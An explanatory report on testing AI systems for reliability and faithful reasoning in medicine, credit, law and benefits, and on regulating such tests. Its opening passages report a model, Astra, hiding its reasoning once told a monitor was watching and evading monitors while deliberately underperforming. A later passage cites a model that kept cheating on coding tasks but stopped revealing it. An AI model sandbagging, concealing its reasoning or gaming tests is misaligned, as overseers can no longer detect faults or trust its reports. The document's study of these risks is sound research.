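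Awareness of monitoring can also affect a model's monitorability score. OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message that a monitor would be reading the reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

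Deliberate underperformance would be harder to catch. OpenAI told two models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all the deliberately wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but less than 11% of those from Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

A model can also behave worse if it suspects it is being tested and decides that nothing in the test is real. That may have happened in AISI's simulation, but AISI still counts Astra's attacks as failures to follow the test's instructions, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. That is reasonable for a test of instruction following, since the rules made no exception for simulations.

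More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI's coding simulation starts from real past tasks, and when another model tried to tell the real record from Astra's simulated one, it was wrong 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of an evaluation on 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models.

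If the assistant only writes replies, the hospital can test it better by having it draft replies to real patient messages for three days, without sending them, while staff answer as usual. This would produce about 3,000 drafts, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% if no draft broke a rule and the messages were unrelated. An agent that changes the appointment book is harder to test this way because someone has to simulate the book's responses, and a mistake in the simulation could let the model detect the test.

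## Arguments for and against requiring these measures in sensitive applications

The hospital would probably run a three-day trial on draft replies without being told to. It is harder to decide whether regulators should require such evidence from every hospital, bank or benefits office. The case for requiring it is strongest in sensitive applications, where a wrong output can injure people or take away something they need before anyone is likely to correct it.

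| Field | A serious failure | Why it is hard to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A reply states an unsafe dose | The patient may take it before anyone notices |
| Credit | A lender rejects an applicant because of an error in her record | The lender never learns whether she would have repaid |
| Law | A draft judgment applies the wrong rule | An appeal can take years |
| Public benefits | An agency wrongly stops a family's food aid | The family goes without in the meantime |
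| Infrastructure | An agent shuts a valve it was told not to touch | The damage can happen within seconds |

Under this definition, whether work is sensitive depends on the task, so one system can do both sensitive and ordinary work. The hospital's assistant does sensitive work when it answers a question about medicines, but not when it gives the visiting hours.

A regulator could require evidence that a system reliably follows instructions, that its stated reasons are its real ones, or both. The two requirements need separate arguments. If an agent causes damage by shutting a valve, for example, an accurate account of its reasons can't undo the damage but may help engineers prevent a repeat.

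### Why leave it to the buyer?

When mistakes are easy to reverse, as when a bank refunds a wrong charge, an organisation can learn from them after launch. A hospital can't undo an overdose, so it needs the evidence from these measures before launch. That evidence has to cover more than average performance, because the failures may all fall on the same patients, such as children who need one particular medicine.

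These are reasons to test, but they don't explain why the law should require it. The best argument for a legal requirement is that buyers can't do all the testing themselves. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked replies, and a small clinic may not have the staff to check them. A developer could test the model once for all its customers.

Each hospital writes its own system prompt and has its own patients, so a developer's test can't show how often a hospital's assistant breaks that hospital's rules. A sensible requirement would therefore have the developer test the model and the hospital test the finished assistant.

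Faithfulness is harder for buyers to check. They often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so they can't run most of the tests. This is a good argument for requiring developers to publish their test results, even if no regulator can say what score is high enough.

### Credit denials and the duty to give true reasons

In the United States, a lender that rejects a credit application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the detailed rules in Regulation B. The requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their finances or correct an error (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*), and a false reason defeats both purposes.

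*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with the loan.

*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The lender also can't tick the nearest item on a sample form if it actually used a different factor, according to the regulation's notes on those forms, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces.

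In 2022, the CFPB stated that the duty applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the regulation's notice duty and the official interpretation remain in force.

A chain of thought probably wouldn't by itself satisfy a lender's duty to give reasons for rejecting an application. If a scoring model rejects the application and a language model only writes the letter, the reasons have to come from the scoring model, because the language model's chain of thought would be about writing the letter. If a language model makes the decision, its chain of thought might name the right factors, but the lender would need evidence of that, since hint tests have shown that a chain of thought can omit a decisive factor.

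This duty is narrower than the strictest kind of faithfulness, though. The lender has to know which factors mattered but doesn't have to explain how or why they counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. It can investigate which factors mattered by changing them in the application and rerunning the model. This gives better evidence than the chain of thought and works even if the provider hides the reasoning.

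### Which reasons are the principal ones?

Even complete knowledge of a model doesn't determine which reasons belong in the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

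Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that divides joint effects between factors by adding the factors in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. The short history contributes nothing when added before the heavy credit use and 4 points when added after it, so its average contribution is 2 points.

| Factor | Points assigned by the bank's method | Fall in the score if only this factor is corrected |
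|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for her credit use were a clerical error, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

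Ranking factors by the last column can fail too. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would appear to cause it in this ranking.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that anyone measuring it has to justify their method by how the explanation will be used. A law that required "faithful explanations" without specifying a measure would let lenders pick whichever one favoured the letters they already send.

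### The European right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of a listed high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Listed systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The right doesn't cover decisions based on systems listed under critical infrastructure.

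Article 86 requires the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If it covered the hospital's referrals, the hospital might have to tell a patient that its assistant had recommended the allergy clinic, that a nurse had accepted the recommendation, and which facts in the referral had led to it. The chain of thought could at most help identify those facts, because the assistant wrote it before the nurse acted. A referral sorter that is high-risk only because it is a medical device would fall outside Article 86.

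Unlike Regulation B, the article doesn't explicitly require explanations to be accurate, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a European consumer group that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. People would find that difficult if the reasons they were given were false.

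According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data-protection law already contains a similar right. It is also unclear when the article will start to apply. The original date was August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but the amending law of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and the text of the article gives no date.

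### A true reason can still be useless

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies language models that explain decisions made by fixed rules. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, but its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family reduces them and reapplies, it is rejected again because of the home.

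Let C be the facts that an explanation cites and the applicant can change, and let R₁ to Rₙ be the separate sets of facts that are each enough for a denial. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

$$C \cap R_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i$$

In other words, the explanation must include at least one fact from every set. The housing explanation cites the assets but misses the home.

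Arunkumar V scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models under seven sets of rules, three for US benefits and four for software access. Among denials with several reasons, 17,859 explanations gave at least one reason correctly and in full, but in 37% of these cases, an applicant who acted on the explanation would still have been denied. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was no better than chance at identifying these inadequate explanations. A strong LLM judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

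The five leading commercial models avoided this failure in 92–99% of denials with several reasons. Most of the reasoning models did noticeably worse when four or more reasons applied. The default prompt caused part of the problem by allowing only two to four sentences, and asking for every applicable rule helped. Even so, the housing letter would satisfy a requirement that explanations be faithful. For decisions like this, an agency would do better to get the full list of rules the family failed from the program that applies them.

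### Clinical evidence

Medicine has no equally simple list of rules, so clinicians may have to rely more on what a model writes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When the researchers added a false hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted answer 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' almost never did.

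The hint was blunt, and the models may have followed it because they treated it as an instruction. Even so, a doctor reading the explanations from two of the three models would not have known the hint was there.

The researchers also blanked out facts the models had cited from each question, one at a time. Only about 10% of these changes altered the answer. They report that blanking out a fact improved answers more often than it harmed them, but accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. These results are compatible because the rates of improvement and harm are percentages of very different totals. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly, so spoiling a small share of the 92 could outweigh fixing a large share of the eight.

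In a separate test, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the lay people rated them all about equally well. The sample is small, but the result supports the argument that patients can't be expected to judge these systems for themselves.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in the questions they gave to models, for example replacing "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic". They could read the reasoning of 11 of their 14 models, most of them small. In 72.9% of the changes they analysed for those models, the reasoning didn't reflect the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

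One of the researchers' own checks weakens their conclusion that such reasoning is decorative. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning that doesn't mention a changed detail may have left out something that didn't affect the answer. The mountain sickness case is more troubling, because the model went on to discuss the acute form.

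### Legal evidence

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models whether the facts of a case violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then replaced the article with an unrelated one. The models nearly always named the article they were asked about, but depending on the model, the verdict changed in only 31–59% of about 30 cases. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts in the five models tested this way, so some of the changes after the replacement were probably noise.

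An unchanged verdict may be correct, because a case can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the two correct answers differ. In a test on contracts, only 12 of 30 cases qualified, and the verdict changed in 50–67% of them.

When two cases have different correct answers, a model that gives the same verdict on both must be wrong on at least one. The result therefore measures ordinary error as well as faithfulness, and someone who knew the correct answers could find the same mistakes without reading the model's reasoning.

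*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) argues that sound legal reasoning should take priority over predicting a court's decision, because courts get their legitimacy from their reasoning. This is a stronger argument for requiring sound reasons than for requiring faithful ones, since an appeal court can examine a judge's written reasons without knowing what first led her to the verdict. Faithfulness matters more in credit, where the legal question is what the lender actually considered.

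### People misreport their reasons too

Nisbett and Wilson's psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

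Hospital consultants don't always know why they chose a clinic, much like a model that fails a hint test. If a hospital accepts this from its consultants, it may seem unreasonable to demand more from its AI assistant. Regulation B does demand true reasons from people, since a loan officer's stated reasons must relate to the factors she actually reviewed, but nobody can test this very precisely.

A common response is that professionals are accountable in other ways. A consultant can lose her licence, her colleagues see her work, and patients can complain about her or sue. This is only partly convincing, because patients can also complain about a hospital that uses a bad assistant.

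Scale of use is a better reason to treat models differently from consultants. Consultants have different blind spots, so a patient can benefit from a second opinion. But if hundreds of hospitals use the same model, a hidden influence could push all their decisions in the same direction, and the second opinion might come from the same model as the first.

Models are also much easier to test than people. In minutes, a tester can give a model the same referral 100 times, with and without a colleague's remark, and have it start fresh each time. A consultant would remember the referral. The comparison with people is therefore a fair objection to demanding perfect explanations from models, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

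### Would a required score destroy the evidence?

Suppose a regulator banned medical models that scored below 80% on a hint test. Young's results show that the choice of grader could decide which models passed. A more serious worry is that developers could train a model on similar tests and reward it for mentioning the hint. The model might learn to report real influences, or it might learn to write "I relied on the consultant's opinion" every time. Its score would rise either way, but in the second case readers couldn't use that statement to tell whether the opinion had influenced the answer.

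Experimental evidence suggests that training pressure on a chain of thought can make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised a model in training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention.

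That experiment penalised disclosure, whereas a hint test rewards it, so the result may not apply to hint tests. Bakker and Anwar also made reasoning more informative through training. The danger depends on how easily a model can pass without being truthful. A test could include cases in which the consultant's opinion had no effect and penalise false claims that it did. A model that always claimed to rely on the opinion would then have a g-mean² of 0.

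The Forum doesn't rule out all training on reasoning. It accepts that process supervision, which rewards a model for individual reasoning steps, may be worthwhile even if it makes the model harder to monitor.

Another answer is to keep the tests out of training and use them only for reporting. OpenAI already reports voluntarily. Guan and colleagues write that it will include monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. They also say it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. OpenAI can drop both commitments at any time, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

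Keeping tests out of training reduces but does not remove the pressure to do well on them. A developer with ten versions of a model can still release the one that scores best, and the Forum encourages developers to use the scores when they choose training methods. Selecting by score gives a model far less opportunity to learn the test than direct training would, but over several generations it could still favour models that merely look good on the test.

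Test questions are also difficult to keep secret. OpenAI has published most of its monitorability datasets so that other developers can use them, and published questions can end up in training data. An outside body could keep its own questions private, but it would need access to the models' raw reasoning.

The training-pressure argument is therefore a strong objection to setting a pass mark based on how the reasoning reads. It is a much weaker objection to requiring reports of private test results that compare a model's stated reasons with what actually changed its answer.

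Reliability targets encourage gaming too, as the model that answered "config" showed. A regulator can see that "config" is a bad answer and add a check for answer quality, but would find it much harder to see that a plausible reason is false.

### False assurance and the cost of delay

A certificate can make people less careful. For example, a nurse who catches 90% of an assistant's faulty replies cuts the share that reach patients from 1% to 0.1%. If certification forces the developer to halve the assistant's error rate to 0.5%, but the nurse then trusts the assistant more and catches only 70% of its faulty replies, the share that reach patients rises to 0.15%.

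A faithfulness certificate could mislead her in a different way, because faithful reasoning can still misread the patient's symptoms.

Testing also delays whatever benefits the system offers patients. Suppose a referral tool would prevent two serious harms a month and cause one every ten months. A three-month delay would allow six harms that the tool would have prevented and avoid 0.3 that it would have caused. Even if the testing then eliminated all of the tool's errors, it would take almost five years to make up the difference.

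If the tool instead caused five serious harms a month, each month of delay would prevent a net three. The hospital doesn't know which kind of tool it has until somebody tests it, so the calculation can't justify skipping the test. The calculation does support faster tests, and lighter ones for tools that would do little damage if they failed.

### Is it enough to check the outcomes?

For many instructions, measuring reliability is enough. An evaluator can check directly whether a reply stated a dose or whether an appointment exists, and the assistant's reasons add little. A regulator could require evidence of reliability for such tasks and ignore reasoning faithfulness.

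Outcome checks are weaker when the right answer becomes known late or never. If a lender rejects someone who would have repaid, the mistake may never show up in missed payments or complaints. Discrimination is also hard to see in single cases, because each rejection may look reasonable.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the stated reasons led to it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical questions and found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. This could be only because the models knew the easier answers well enough to give them regardless of their explanations. The finding matters most when a doctor uses the explanation to decide whether the same advice would suit a different patient.

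### Other ways to limit the harm

An organisation can also reduce the harm a model does without first showing that the model is reliable or faithful. How well this works depends on the task:

| Measure | Advice about medicines | Denial of credit or benefits | Agent that controls equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Useful if the nurse has time to read properly | A plausible false reason may persuade the reviewer | Often too slow |
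| Narrow permissions | Little help, because the words do the harm | Little help, because the system is allowed to deny | Very useful, because the agent can't reach what it mustn't touch |
| Independent checks of outputs | A program or LLM judge can look for doses | A program can reapply the rules, or staff can rerun the case with one fact changed | A separate device can enforce limits on pressure or speed |
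| Staged release | Finds common faults | Finds little, because wrong denials stay hidden | Engineers can start with advice only |

Human review works better if the reviewer forms their own judgment instead of just agreeing with the model's explanation. For the riskiest referrals, the hospital could have a nurse choose a clinic before she sees the assistant's choice, and look more closely at the referral when the two choices differ. This takes more of her time, so it would be hard to do for every referral.

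Combining checks helps most when they miss different things. Suppose the assistant states a dose in 1% of drafts, a program catches 80% of those, and an LLM judge catches 90%. If their misses are unrelated, 0.02% of drafts get through with a dose. If the judge misses only drafts that the program also misses, such as those with the wording "take two of the usual tablets", 0.1% get through, the same as with the judge alone.

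Staged release limits how many people an early fault can affect, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. A first stage of 1,000 replies has about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

Narrow permissions come closest to replacing a reliability requirement, because they still apply when the model doesn't follow its instructions. A hospital that lets its agent change only one appointment at a time needs much less evidence that the agent is reliable than one that lets it edit the whole schedule.

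Such restrictions don't give a rejected applicant a true reason for the decision. If a lender can't establish that reason from a language model, it can use a simpler scoring model to make the decision and use the language model to write a letter explaining the reasons in plain English. Staff or a program can then check the letter against the factors the scoring model used.
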